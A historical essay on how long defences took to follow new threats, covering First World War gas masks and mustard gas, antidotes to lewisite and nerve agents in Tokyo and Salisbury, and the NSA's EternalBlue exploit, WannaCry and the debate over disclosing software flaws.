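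The division had 1,260 gas casualties. Royal Irish says that the gas overwhelmed the PH helmet and that rumours of poor discipline were unjustified. Auld attributes the losses to surprise and says that well-kept helmets gave good protection. Both explanations are probably partly right. Jones confirms that strong clouds could get through the cloth, while Auld's account of one company suggests that training mattered. Twenty men had joined it from England the day before with only one lecture as preparation. The gas injured all twenty and nobody else in the company.

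Two days later the wind turned during another attack and carried the gas back over the Germans, killing 1,100 of them, according to captured documents. Berlin examined 800 masks from the casualties and found a third so defective that the wearer was certain to breathe gas. In a check of masks from the whole Western Front, 11.5% had similar faults, so the number of masks issued would have overstated the number of protected soldiers by more than a tenth.

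A better British mask already existed. In July 1915 Edward Harrison, a pharmaceutical chemist, began work on a respirator that held its chemicals in a separate box, though the War Office preferred to keep improving the hood. The absorbent granules crumbled into choking dust when soft and stopped working when hardened. The forty-ninth attempt succeeded, and by the end of 1915 the team had a filter box joined by a tube to a facepiece.

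The army gave 200,000 of these large box respirators to gunners and machine-gunners between February and June 1916. Most of the infantry at Hulluch still had cloth hoods. Royal Irish says that soldiers with the small box respirator fared better there, and that this sped up production. Those soldiers probably had the large model, since Jones dates the general issue of the small one to August 1916. Within about five months of that issue, every man at the front had a small box respirator. Harrison's team had needed about six months to make a working mask, and the army took another year to get it to everybody.

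Another advantage of the box over the hood was that chemists could change the filter to stop a new gas and keep the rest of the mask. The British had begun using a chemical of their own that passed through filters as fine particles, and between April and June 1917 they issued troops around Ypres with a filter extension to stop such particles. On 10 July the Germans fired their first Blue Cross shells, which worked on the same principle and were supposed to make men sneeze until they tore their masks off. The shells rarely broke the chemical up finely enough to pass through filters, so they were an easy test of the extension.

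### Mustard gas and the tests on cats

Two nights later, on 12 July 1917, the Germans fired 50,000 shells of mustard gas into Ypres. Mustard gas, an oily liquid that evaporates slowly, took the British by surprise although their own chemists had examined it in 1916. Ernest Starling, who directed British research on protection against gas, had ordered experiments on cats. Jones writes that the British rejected the substance because it was not lethal enough, and that the French reached the same conclusion. The experimenters had not noticed that it could poison people for hours or days after release.

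Starling was responsible for defence, but the experiments measured how well mustard gas killed, which mattered more to an attacker. A poison that disables many people for weeks but kills few of them does badly in such tests. The German scientists made much the same mistake. They found injuries to the eyes and lungs in tests on monkeys but did not mention the skin in their reports, although the German chemist Viktor Meyer had described the gas's effect on skin in 1886. Most German gas experts thought it was useful for little except killing cats. Fritz Haber, who ran the German programme, proposed it anyway because the generals wanted something that would make ground unusable before the British offensive.

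According to Auld, the box respirator kept mustard gas vapour out completely, but men had little reason to wear it for long, because the gas smells faintly of garlic or mustard and at first causes only slight irritation. *Poisoning by "Mustard" Gas* (Stack, Coombs and Rolfe, 1920) describes 67 of the first patients at a British hospital in France. Of these, 53 had used their masks, and most of these men thought they had taken them off too soon, believing that the gas had gone. The others included men who were asleep when the gas reached them and men who said nobody had ordered them to put masks on. Eye symptoms began between one and 48 hours after exposure, too late to serve as a warning.

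Even a mask that was never taken off left the rest of the body exposed to mustard gas. The liquid soaked into clothing, and the vapour attacked sweaty skin under the uniform. Of the 67 patients, 49 had skin injuries, which appeared about four days after exposure on average and sometimes as late as 14. Lewisite and the nerve agents, which later chemists had to prepare for, can also enter through the skin. Auld thought the blisters were of secondary importance, because few soldiers left the line because of them alone. Eye and lung injuries accounted for most of the army's lost strength, and a mask worn for long enough would have prevented them.

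British scientists identified mustard gas within three days from unexploded shells. Finding a chemical to destroy it was also quick, because bleaching powder (chloride of lime) worked and was already in use as a disinfectant. The Germans relied on the powder too, and their captured instructions ordered troops to keep this secret. But there was never enough powder for all the contaminated ground, so the teams spreading it treated key points and closed off the rest.

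Protective clothing took longer to develop than masks and worked less well. The French issued oil-soaked uniforms in late August 1917. The British tested French gloves and boots and found that mustard gas came through them. They also made hooded overalls of oiled cloth, but the army's chemical advisers judged that the injuries did not justify special clothing and concentrated on training. The army issued protective clothing again from March 1918, but soldiers seldom had it at hand when they needed it. Decontamination broke down that year, and at one point some 30,000 British soldiers were in hospital with mustard injuries.

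Four casualty clearing stations admitted 2,143 men after the first bombardment, and 95 of them (4.4%) died. Within three weeks there were about 14,000 British mustard cases, more than gas shells had caused in the whole previous year. The official British total for the war, which Nicholson-Roberts calls a gross underestimate, is 180,983 gas casualties and 6,062 deaths. It does not separate the gases, but a minimum share for mustard can be estimated. Jones gives 3,000 to 4,000 cases a week for September and October 1918, or roughly 26,000 to 35,000. Adding the first three weeks brings this to 40,000 to 49,000, between 22% and 27% of the official casualty total. These periods cover less than twelve weeks of the sixteen months in which the Germans used mustard gas, so the true share must be considerably higher.

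### The dates

| Threat | Defenders knew | Countermeasure | First use against the Allies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | Deserters' warnings, by mid-April 1915 | Soaked pads, days after the attack | 22 April 1915 | No working countermeasure |
| Phosgene | Likely by July 1915; later confirmed by captured notes | P helmet, by September 1915 | 19 December 1915, against the British | Harm reduced |
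| Denser phosgene clouds | Possible from December 1915 | Large box respirator, end of 1915 | 27 April 1916 | Made, but few infantry had it |
| Blue Cross | Own use of a similar chemical, by spring 1917 | Particle filter, April to June 1917 | 10 July 1917 | Little harm, partly because the shells were poor |
| Mustard gas | Own tests, 1916 | Masks for eyes and lungs; skin protection late and partial | 12 July 1917 | Harm reduced for eyes and lungs; no working countermeasure for skin |

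From July 1915, the British had about five months before the phosgene attack, and they took two or three to develop the P helmet and begin issuing it. They were this quick because they knew which gas to stop and already had a hood in production that needed only new cloth, a valve and a different chemical. They had at least half a year to prepare for mustard gas, longer than for phosgene, but did not use that time. Altering the filter would not have been enough, because mustard gas also burns skin that a mask does not cover.

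## Antidotes to lewisite and nerve agents, from 1940 to Salisbury

Masks could not stop poisons that went through the skin, such as mustard gas, so scientists also looked for antidotes that could counteract a poison already in the body. British scientists developed a good one for lewisite, an arsenic-based weapon, but the British army never had to use it against an attack. Doctors did have to use antidotes to nerve agents after people were poisoned in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and in and around the English city of Salisbury in 2018. This was difficult because the victims were civilians, and doctors had to work out what was wrong with them before choosing a drug.

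### British anti-lewisite

The American chemist Winford Lee Lewis developed lewisite for the US Army late in the First World War, but the war ended before anyone could use it. Lewisite is an oily liquid that blisters the skin and damages the lungs, much as mustard gas does. It also contains arsenic, which can poison the rest of the body.

Rudolph Peters, the professor of biochemistry at Oxford, began a search for antidotes to lewisite and mustard gas in the first fortnight of the Second World War. By July 1940 his colleagues Lloyd Stocken and Robert Thompson had made a compound that worked against lewisite. They called it British anti-lewisite, or BAL. The search found no antidote to mustard gas.

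Arsenic poisons cells by binding to pairs of sulphur atoms on enzymes they need to get energy from food. The Oxford team wanted a small molecule that would bind arsenic more tightly than the enzymes did. BAL has two neighbouring sulphur groups that bind the arsenic atom, forming a stable five-atom ring. This frees the enzyme to work again, and the body gets rid of the ring. According to *Chelation in Metal Intoxication* (Flora and Pachauri, 2010), BAL works best immediately after exposure.

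The team turned BAL into an ointment. *Professor R A Peters (1889-1982)*, Wellcome Collection's description of his papers, records tests on guinea pigs, rabbits, monkeys, horses and finally human volunteers. Peters also corresponded with the production planning office of Boots, the drug company, so the work had gone well beyond the laboratory.

Nobody knows how well the ointment would have worked in battle. Japan used lewisite in China, but no enemy used it against British or American troops. Both sides in Europe had large stocks of poison gas and feared retaliation. Lewisite also breaks down quickly in damp conditions, which made it a worse weapon than its developers had hoped. *Current approaches of the management of mercury poisoning* credits BAL with reducing injuries and deaths among Allied soldiers, but it cannot have done so by protecting them from lewisite attacks. Any soldiers it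 helped were probably victims of accidents or syphilis patients harmed by arsenic-based drugs.

BAL's first important medical use was in those patients. Doctors later gave it for arsenic, mercury and gold poisoning, and from 1951 for Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body. It has serious side effects, the injections are painful, and it can move some metals into the brain. Newer drugs have therefore replaced it in most cases, according to *A Review on Coordination Properties of Thiol-Containing Chelating Agents*, and doctors now reserve it for life-threatening poisoning with arsenic or lead. It is still the only treatment American regulators have approved for lewisite poisoning of the whole body. *British anti-Lewisite (BAL) reduces the severity of systemic and local responses* adds that they have approved nothing for lewisite injuries to the eye.

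The antidote came 22 years after the weapon, but only ten months after the wartime search began. Governments might have had it sooner if they had funded a search in the 1920s. But biochemists were still learning then how much enzymes depend on their sulphur groups, and without that knowledge the Oxford team would not have known what kind of molecule to look for.

### How nerve agents work, and how the drugs counter them

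The German chemist Gerhard Schrader accidentally discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, in 1936 while looking for insecticides at IG Farben. Sarin followed in 1938, and another German group discovered soman in 1944. Germany produced thousands of tonnes of tabun but did not use it. The Allies knew almost nothing about these agents until April 1945, when their troops captured shells with an unfamiliar filling. Scientists at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory near Salisbury, identified it.

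A nerve passes a signal to a muscle or gland by releasing a chemical, acetylcholine. An enzyme called acetylcholinesterase then breaks the acetylcholine down, which ends the signal. Nerve agents block this enzyme, so acetylcholine builds up and the signals do not stop. The pupils shrink to points, glands pour out sweat and saliva, airways fill with fluid and the heart slows. Muscles twitch and then stop working. Victims who die usually do so because they can no longer breathe.

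Lord Hughes's public inquiry into the Salisbury poisonings heard that a lethal dose of the nerve agent VX on the skin is about the size of eight grains of sand. In *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess*, Hughes (2025) also warns that no antidote is certain to work.

Doctors have three main drugs, and each acts at a different point.

Atropine, an old drug from deadly nightshade, blocks acetylcholine's action on the glands, airways and heart. It dries up fluid in the airways and speeds up the heart, but it doesn't free the enzyme that nerve agents block, and it does nothing for paralysed breathing muscles. Hospitals already had atropine in 1945, so the Allies had a partial treatment almost as soon as they had nerve agents.

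Oximes repair the enzyme itself by pulling the nerve agent off it. Researchers in the United States and Britain reported the best-known one, pralidoxime, in 1955. It can restore function in the muscles that atropine does not help, so doctors use the two together.

The oxime has to be given quickly, because the bond between agent and enzyme changes over time. Part of the agent breaks off and the rest binds so tightly that pralidoxime cannot remove it, a process chemists call ageing. Half of the blocked enzyme ages in about five hours with sarin, but in about two minutes with soman. Ten minutes after exposure, an oxime could still rescue about 98% of the enzyme blocked by sarin, but only about 3% of the enzyme blocked by soman. Few soldiers exposed to soman could expect an injection quickly enough to make a difference.

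Pyridostigmine helps protect soldiers against soman, but they have to take it before the attack. It attaches to some of the enzyme that nerve agents block, roughly a fifth to two-fifths of it in the blood, so the nerve agent cannot attach there. After some hours the drug lets go, leaving a small reserve of working enzyme, perhaps enough to keep the soldier breathing. The tablets do little by themselves, so soldiers still need atropine and an oxime after exposure.

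American and British troops took pyridostigmine tablets as protection against nerve agents in the Gulf War of 1991, 46 years after the Allies learned of the German agents. Iraq had used tabun against Iranian troops in 1984 but did not attack the American or British troops with nerve agents. American regulators formally approved the tablets for use against soman in 2003 based on animal experiments, because exposing volunteers to a lethal dose would be unethical. Some researchers have since suspected that the tablets contributed to illness among Gulf War veterans.

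Western soldiers have a layered defence. They wear masks and suits, carry automatic injectors and train to use them, and commanders who expect an attack can order them to take tablets beforehand. No enemy attack has tested the whole system. It also depends on expecting an attack, which civilians have no reason to do.

### The Tokyo subway, 1995

On 20 March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died and more than 5,000 went to hospital. The sarin was impure, and a purer batch would probably have killed many more.

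Japanese doctors had some warning, because the cult had killed several people with sarin in Matsumoto nine months earlier. The fire department still first reported a different chemical, acetonitrile. About three hours after the attack, the police announced that the poison was sarin. By then, doctors had seen hundreds of people with pinpoint pupils, and a doctor who had treated victims in Matsumoto had phoned one of the main hospitals to point out the resemblance.

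Hospitals stocked atropine and pralidoxime mainly to treat poisoning by farm insecticides, which act on people in the same way as nerve agents, though more weakly. One hospital's stock could not treat hundreds of patients, so suppliers rushed in more pralidoxime from other parts of the country. Passengers and station staff had no antidotes or protective equipment, and many rescuers and hospital workers, who also lacked protective equipment, developed symptoms themselves.

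The use of sarin also favoured the defence. Sarin ages over hours, so pralidoxime could still help patients who reached hospital mid-morning. Against soman, it would have been almost useless by then. The drugs saved lives in Tokyo, but hospitals stocked them more because of insecticides than because of the shells captured in 1945.

### Salisbury, March 2018

Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in a secret programme in the 1970s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, several of the scientists, including Vil Mirzayanov, made the programme public. Russia left Novichoks out of its declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Laboratories in several countries studied the agents, and scientists shared the exact chemical structures to a limited extent.

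On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer living in Salisbury after a prisoner exchange, collapsed on a bench in the city centre with his daughter Yulia. Agents of the Russian state had put a Novichok nerve agent on the handle of his front door. The paramedics saw pinpoint pupils, which opiates also cause, and suspected an overdose. Overdoses were not unusual in that part of the city. They gave Skripal naloxone, which reverses opiates, without visible effect.

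Skripal then received the right drug by accident. Somebody knocked over a bag in the rush to clear his airway, the vials got mixed up, and a paramedic who meant to give more naloxone injected atropine. Hughes thinks the injection did no harm and may have done some good. Yulia received no atropine and was in worse condition when they reached hospital. This is weak evidence for early atropine because she also weighed less than her father, though he had probably absorbed the larger dose.

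The hospital also began by treating an overdose. That evening police found Skripal's past through an internet search, which the intensive care consultant had also made. A police officer with training in chemical incidents had meanwhile matched seven of twelve symptoms of nerve agent poisoning. Police telephoned scientific advisers overnight, who were mainly able to discount radiation. On Monday the doctors noticed that the patients still had low blood pressure, very low temperature and missing reflexes, and they arranged tests of the enzyme that nerve agents block. The results came at about 4 a.m. on Tuesday, roughly a day and a half after the collapse.

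Tokyo's doctors recognised nerve agent poisoning within a few hours, but they had hundreds of patients with the same symptoms. Salisbury's doctors had only two patients, and an overdose was a much more likely explanation there. If Skripal had been an ordinary pensioner, they would have had less reason to test for a nerve agent.

The enzyme test shows that something has blocked the enzyme, but not what. To name the agent, a specialist laboratory has to look for traces of particular chemicals, which it must already know. Porton Down knew them and definitively identified the agent as a Novichok. Theresa May, the prime minister, told Parliament on 12 March, eight days after the attack, that it belonged to the Novichok group. Independent laboratories working for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed the result. The agent was so pure that a state had almost certainly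 made it.

This knowledge helped the police investigation and the government's case against Russia more than it helped the Skripals' treatment. The doctors gave them atropine, pralidoxime and hyoscine, a drug related to atropine that also acts on the brain, and they could have chosen the same drugs after the enzyme test alone. Experts told the inquiry that Novichoks probably block the enzyme irreversibly, which makes pralidoxime much less useful. No laboratory had a specific antidote. Scientists at Porton Down advised the hospital closely throughout, and their advice probably helped the patients more than identifying the poison did. Both Skripals survived after weeks of intensive care, and Hughes is clear that they would have died without care of that standard.

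Knowing about the agent could not protect people who touched it before anyone had identified it. Three police officers entered Skripal's house early on Monday in suits, goggles, gloves and masks. One of them, Nick Bailey, opened the front door. When his goggles steamed up, he pushed them up with a contaminated glove, and he spent about 16 days in intensive care. Another officer stayed outside and only lent the team his torch and body camera, but soon after he took them back, one of his pupils shrank and his head felt fuzzy. Investigators did not identify the door handle as the source until 17 March.

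### Amesbury, June 2018

The attackers had also left behind a bottle of Novichok that looked like perfume. Charlie Rowley, who often picked up discarded things, apparently found it somewhere and gave it to his partner, Dawn Sturgess. On the morning of 30 June she collapsed at his flat in Amesbury, seven miles from Salisbury.

Rowley called for an ambulance at 10:14, and the first paramedic arrived nine minutes later. Sturgess had already stopped breathing, and then her heart had stopped. It took about half an hour or longer to restart it, and by then her brain had gone too long without oxygen. She died on 8 July, aged 44. Medical experts unanimously told the inquiry that by the time the first paramedic reached her, nobody could have saved her, whatever drugs the paramedic carried. An antidote could have helped only if it was already in the flat, with someone who knew what had happened.

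Rowley fell ill that afternoon, and this time the preparations worked. The paramedics, Ben Channon and Lee Martin, worked in Salisbury and knew about the Skripals. Rowley was sweating and dribbling heavily, and his muscles were rigid, which did not fit an overdose. They put on protective clothing, asked for a hazardous materials team and injected atropine, some of it from an automatic injector that also contains pralidoxime. An expert in emergency care told the inquiry that the treatment was exemplary and might have made a key contribution to saving Rowley's life.

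Many ambulances had recently begun carrying the injector, and the regional ambulance service had sent its staff the instructions in 2017, so the device had probably arrived before the Skripals collapsed. The paramedics who treated them suspected opiates and had no reason to use it. The difference by June was that ambulance crews in Salisbury had seen a nerve agent poisoning or knew colleagues who had.

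The police had not learned the same lesson. They knew that Rowley used drugs, decided that he had overdosed, and went through the cordon against a paramedic's warning. Public Health England, the national health protection agency, had sent doctors descriptions of nerve agent symptoms in March. A police note on the symptoms went only to specialist advisers and commanders. None of this material warned that nerve agent poisoning is easy to mistake for an opiate overdose, and paramedics received such a warning only in July. Hughes finds that the police could and should have received the warning too, although it would not have changed what happened to either patient.

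### Could a warning have saved Dawn Sturgess?

A warning not to pick up anything you had not dropped might have protected Sturgess better than any drug. The government gave that advice in July, after the Amesbury poisoning, but not in March. Notes of a meeting on 9 March record a plan to tell the public not to pick up unidentified containers, and a 15 March paper on worst cases included somebody accidentally finding discarded poison. Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, believed for years that she had given the advice in March. Hughes found no record of it and concluded that officials had most likely decided against giving it.

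Sturgess's family argued that the advice was simple and might have stopped Rowley from taking the bottle, or Sturgess from accepting it. Hughes thinks the decision not to issue it was reasonable at the time. Trained assassins seemed unlikely to abandon such a poison where anybody could find it. If they had, it might have been anywhere on their route, including London and its airports, and a warning that broad could have overwhelmed the police and hospitals with false alarms. Rowley had probably found the bottle before any such advice would have gone out, and Hughes thinks it is impossible to say whether he or Sturgess would have remembered the advice in June.

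There is less reason to keep the symptoms secret. Once the government had announced a nerve agent attack, telling every police officer the symptoms revealed nothing sensitive.

### The dates

| Threat and people at risk | Defenders knew | Countermeasure | First use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewisite, British and American soldiers | 1918 | BAL, July 1940 | Never against them | Untested in battle |
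| Tabun and sarin, Western soldiers | April 1945 | Atropine at once; pralidoxime, 1955 | 1984, against Iran | Untested by the soldiers who had it |
| Soman, Western soldiers | 1945 | Pyridostigmine, in wide use by 1991 | No known use | Untested in battle |
| Sarin, Tokyo passengers | 1945; in Japan, the Matsumoto attack of 1994 | Atropine and pralidoxime in hospitals | 20 March 1995 | Harm reduced |
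| Novichok, the Skripals and Rowley | Public from the 1990s | Atropine and intensive care | 4 March 2018 | Harm reduced |
| Novichok, Sturgess | March 2018, in the area | None that could reach her in time | 30 June 2018 | No working countermeasure |

Western armies had 39 years between the captured shells and the first battlefield use of a nerve agent, enough time to build a defence for trained soldiers, though pyridostigmine came into wide use only later. Porton Down had already studied Novichoks, so it could identify the poison within about a week, but that was too late to guide the first treatment. Civilians benefited much less from the head start. Pralidoxime was 62 years old when the ambulance service covering Salisbury sent out instructions for its injectors, and in March 2018 the drug most likely to help Sergei Skripal was given to him by mistake.

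## EternalBlue and WannaCry: an intelligence agency's exploit becomes a worm

Pralidoxime took decades to reach ambulances, but Microsoft can offer a finished patch to every supported Windows computer the same day. On 14 March 2017 it released a patch for a flaw that the NSA had been secretly exploiting with a program called EternalBlue. Fifty-nine days later WannaCry, a program built around a copy of EternalBlue, still infected more than 200,000 computers, including many in English hospitals.

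### From secret exploit to public weapon

The flaw was in Server Message Block (SMB), the part of Windows that computers on a network use to share files. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), the notice that came with the patch, warned that attackers could run their own code on a computer by sending it certain messages. They needed no password, and the user did not have to click on anything.

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to a Washington Post report quoted in NextDraft's *Blue Hauls*. A former official called the intelligence it produced "unreal", according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) recounts that the exploit so alarmed some officials that they discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw. But the agency kept the exploit.

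In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The first batch attacked products from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. Fortune (2016) reported that the officials investigating the theft doubted both early theories, which blamed a leaker like Edward Snowden or a Russian break-in at NSA headquarters. Goodin reports in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that the NSA warned Microsoft once it learned that it had lost EternalBlue as well. The exact date of the warning is not public.

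| Date | Event | Days from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2016 | Buckeye, a spy group linked to China, first uses a related NSA tool | 348 before |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 after |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry | 59 after |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya | 105 after |

If the NSA had the exploit for exactly five years before WannaCry, Windows users had a patch for about 3% of that time.

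Administrators also had little idea how urgent the update was. *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (CISA, 2017), a short notice that the US government's computer emergency team published on 16 March, urged them to install it but did not mention that anybody had a working exploit. Microsoft had postponed its February updates, so the March release contained two months' worth. Trend Micro, a security company, picked out a different SMB fix as notable in its summary and listed this one as also included. According to Goodin, NSA officials failed to tell the outside world how severe the flaw was. A stronger warning would also have drawn attackers' attention to the flaw, but the agency already knew that thieves had the exploit.

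### Why a two-month-old patch was not enough

WannaCry was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. It was also a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help, so each unpatched computer puts others at risk.

Suppose that an infected computer can reach k others before somebody unplugs it, and that a share p of them have the patch. Early in an outbreak, it infects k(1 − p) new computers on average, and the outbreak grows as long as

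k(1 − p) > 1

If k is 30 (an invented number), each infected computer infects 15 others when half of computers have the patch, and three when 90% have it. The worm stops growing only when about 97% have it. Few large organisations patch that thoroughly in two months. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI and software flaws, cites evidence that a patch for ordinary office software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

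The best official account of the damage is the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which covers the National Health Service (NHS) in England. It reports that WannaCry locked staff out of their devices at 34 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and similar services. At least 46 other trusts reported no infection but were disrupted, often because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were lost. At least 139 of these were urgent referrals for possible cancer. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient.

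Old software was only a small part of the problem, because most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft had patched in March. More than 90% of NHS devices used Windows 7, and about 5% still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft no longer issued free patches. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install the patch, but the Department of Health had no formal way to find out whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack and failed all of them, but it could not force them to fix anything.

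The only measured patching rate is for the doctors' practices. By the evening of 14 May, 44% had installed the necessary patches. This was after two days of emergency work, so the share was presumably lower on the morning of the attack.

Some trusts had good reasons for delay. Mergers had left them with many versions of Windows, and some scanners ran a built-in copy of XP that only the manufacturer could update. Microsoft released a free XP patch on 13 May, so quickly that it had probably already written one for customers who paid for extended support. But the National Audit Office found that any trust could have kept the worm out, with or without the patch, by managing its internet firewalls properly.

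### The domain name that stopped WannaCry

Before encrypting anything, WannaCry tried to contact a website with a long, meaningless name and shut itself down if it got an answer. Nobody owned the name until 12 May, when the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed it in the code and registered it for about ten dollars to track the infections. From then on, most new copies of the worm reached the site and stopped. WannaCry's creators may have included the check to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer any request.

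The National Audit Office's figures give some idea of what this accident prevented. Of the 34 trusts locked out, 29 were in the two regions the worm reached early in the day. Between 15 May and mid-September, the NHS identified 92 more organisations whose systems had tried to contact the site, though some may have done so while checking their own security. Contacting the site did not remove the flaw from any computer.

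NotPetya, which appeared on 27 June, was a different program that never checked that name, so Hutchins's registration did not stop it. Hackers whom the British and American governments later identified as Russian military planted it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no real way to recover their files. Researchers found that NotPetya would not run on a computer that already had a file with a particular name, but administrators had to create that file on each machine. Hutchins's registration had protected computers from WannaCry without any action by their owners.

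The patch gave only partial protection against NotPetya. The worm used EternalBlue and another leaked NSA exploit, EternalRomance, but it also collected passwords from each infected computer and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could be enough to infect a network of patched ones. In terms of the inequality above, wider patching reduced the number of ways in but no longer reliably reduced k(1 − p). Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya in the billions of dollars each.

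### Buckeye and the end of exclusive possession

Symantec's *Buckeye*, published in May 2019, suggests that the NSA was not the only group with at least one of these tools before the theft. Symantec found that the hacking group Buckeye, also known as APT3, attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and a Belgian educational institution an hour later. The group installed a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA program that gives an intruder continued access to a computer, more than four months before the Shadow Brokers published anything and over a year before they published DoublePulsar.

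Buckeye's tool exploited two flaws but did not use EternalBlue. The first was a related SMB flaw that EternalRomance also exploited, and the second was one that no NSA tool is known to have used. Microsoft patched the first in March 2017 and the second only in March 2019.

Symantec does not know how Buckeye got DoublePulsar, but thinks it may have rebuilt the tool from network traffic recorded during an NSA attack. Buckeye's version could attack newer editions of Windows than the leaked one, and Buckeye never used the NSA's program for managing its tools. Both facts suggest that Buckeye captured a limited amount of material, rather than getting the tool through the theft that supplied the Shadow Brokers. Symantec considers it less likely that the tool came from a badly secured NSA server or a rogue insider.

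If Symantec's explanation is right, the NSA exposed the tool by using it. An exploit has to reach the target's computer, where a competent target may record it. IBTimes UK quotes a former official who had worried that a target could capture EternalBlue this way and turn it on the United States, making "the entire Department of Defense" vulnerable. According to CBS News, Buckeye does not seem to have used these tools on targets in the United States, though by Symantec's account its earlier espionage was mainly against organisations based there. Symantec's Eric Chien told CBS that the company had never seen such a case before. There may have been others, since nobody noticed this one for two years.

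### The process for deciding whether to tell

The US government decides whether to keep a flaw secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the interests at stake. Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, six months after WannaCry, an agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which informs the other agencies. Agencies with an interest argue for telling the product's maker or for keeping the flaw secret, and a board drawn from the intelligence agencies and departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security decides, by a vote if necessary. Each year the board reviews every flaw it has kept secret. Agencies need not submit flaws covered by certain confidentiality agreements, such as those with foreign partners.

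Techdirt interprets the press reports to mean that the NSA submitted EternalBlue for interagency review only when it could no longer prevent publication. If so, other departments could not consider whether to disclose the flaw for most of the time the agency knew about it. The NSA had also kept quiet about the attack that DES resisted, but its silence about EternalBlue left Windows users with no defence.

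Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, condemned governments for stockpiling flaws and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles, according to Fortune (2017). SC Magazine reported that unnamed NSA officials defended their use of EternalBlue as necessary for foreign intelligence. Much of the debate depends on how often somebody else finds the same flaw. If such rediscovery is rare, telling the software's maker removes a flaw that attackers would probably not have used. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that a board acting in good faith would then seldom vote to disclose.

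### How often others find the same flaw

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart 2017), a RAND Corporation study, drew on records of 207 exploits that a private research group had built between 2002 and 2016. The flaws behind them stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the group's stock in a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how many of 2,679 flaws in four open-source projects had reports from more than one independent finder. Nearly all the flaws were rated high or critical.

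| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox browser | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the duplicates arrived within a month of the first report.

The two studies measured different things. RAND compared one group's private stock with what became public, so it could not detect when a Chinese or Russian agency had found the same flaw and kept it secret. *Taking Stock* counted every case in which two people reported the same flaw to the software's maker, including reports from the maker's own testers. Bounty hunters search popular browsers intensively, often with similar automated tools, and tend to find similar flaws. RAND's group wanted flaws it could turn into reliable exploits, and may have searched in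 places that others ignored. The group's stock is probably more like an intelligence agency's, but the sample is small and the data are secret.

*Taking Stock* stops counting rediscoveries once a patch appears, usually after weeks or months, so it misses any that come later. It also misses some earlier ones. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. The first version, from July 2017, also overstated the rediscovery rate for Chrome because it counted repeat reports from Google's own testing system. In that version, Herr and colleagues suggested that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected each year. They dropped the calculation from the revision because nobody outside government knows what those flaws are like.

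Even RAND's lower figures imply a real risk for an agency that keeps a flaw as long as the NSA kept this one. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than 18 months, so a newly found one had at least a one-in-four chance of lasting less than five years. Ablon and Bogart set out the case for keeping flaws and the case for disclosing them. A small overlap may mean that software contains so many flaws that fixing one protects people very little, or that a flaw is so hard to find that it is safe to keep. But the overlap is not zero, and the harm when someone else finds the same flaw could be severe enough to justify disclosing all of them.

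Neither study's rediscovery rate includes theft or capture. Nobody is known to have found the EternalBlue flaw independently, so it would have counted as secret until the month Microsoft patched it. *Taking Stock* estimates that outsiders had already found only one of the five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' release.

### Rediscovery since AI began finding flaws

Both studies predate AI models that can find serious flaws. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were sending in the same flaw while it was still under embargo, the agreed period of secrecy. Lang cited this in support of another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, who had advised treating any flaw found by a language model as already public. In the same discussion, Bagnall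 (2026), a developer of Samba, which lets other systems share files with Windows, estimated that people report perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs more than once.

Bagnall's figure of a third is far above RAND's 5.7% a year, but it is an informal estimate that also covers less serious bugs. The bug bounty company Bugcrowd had already told Herr and colleagues in 2017 that duplicates existed for 16.9% of the flaws in its most serious tier and 28.1% of those in the second. Bagnall's figure is therefore only weak evidence of an increase, while Lang's observation that duplicates arrive during embargoes is more direct evidence.

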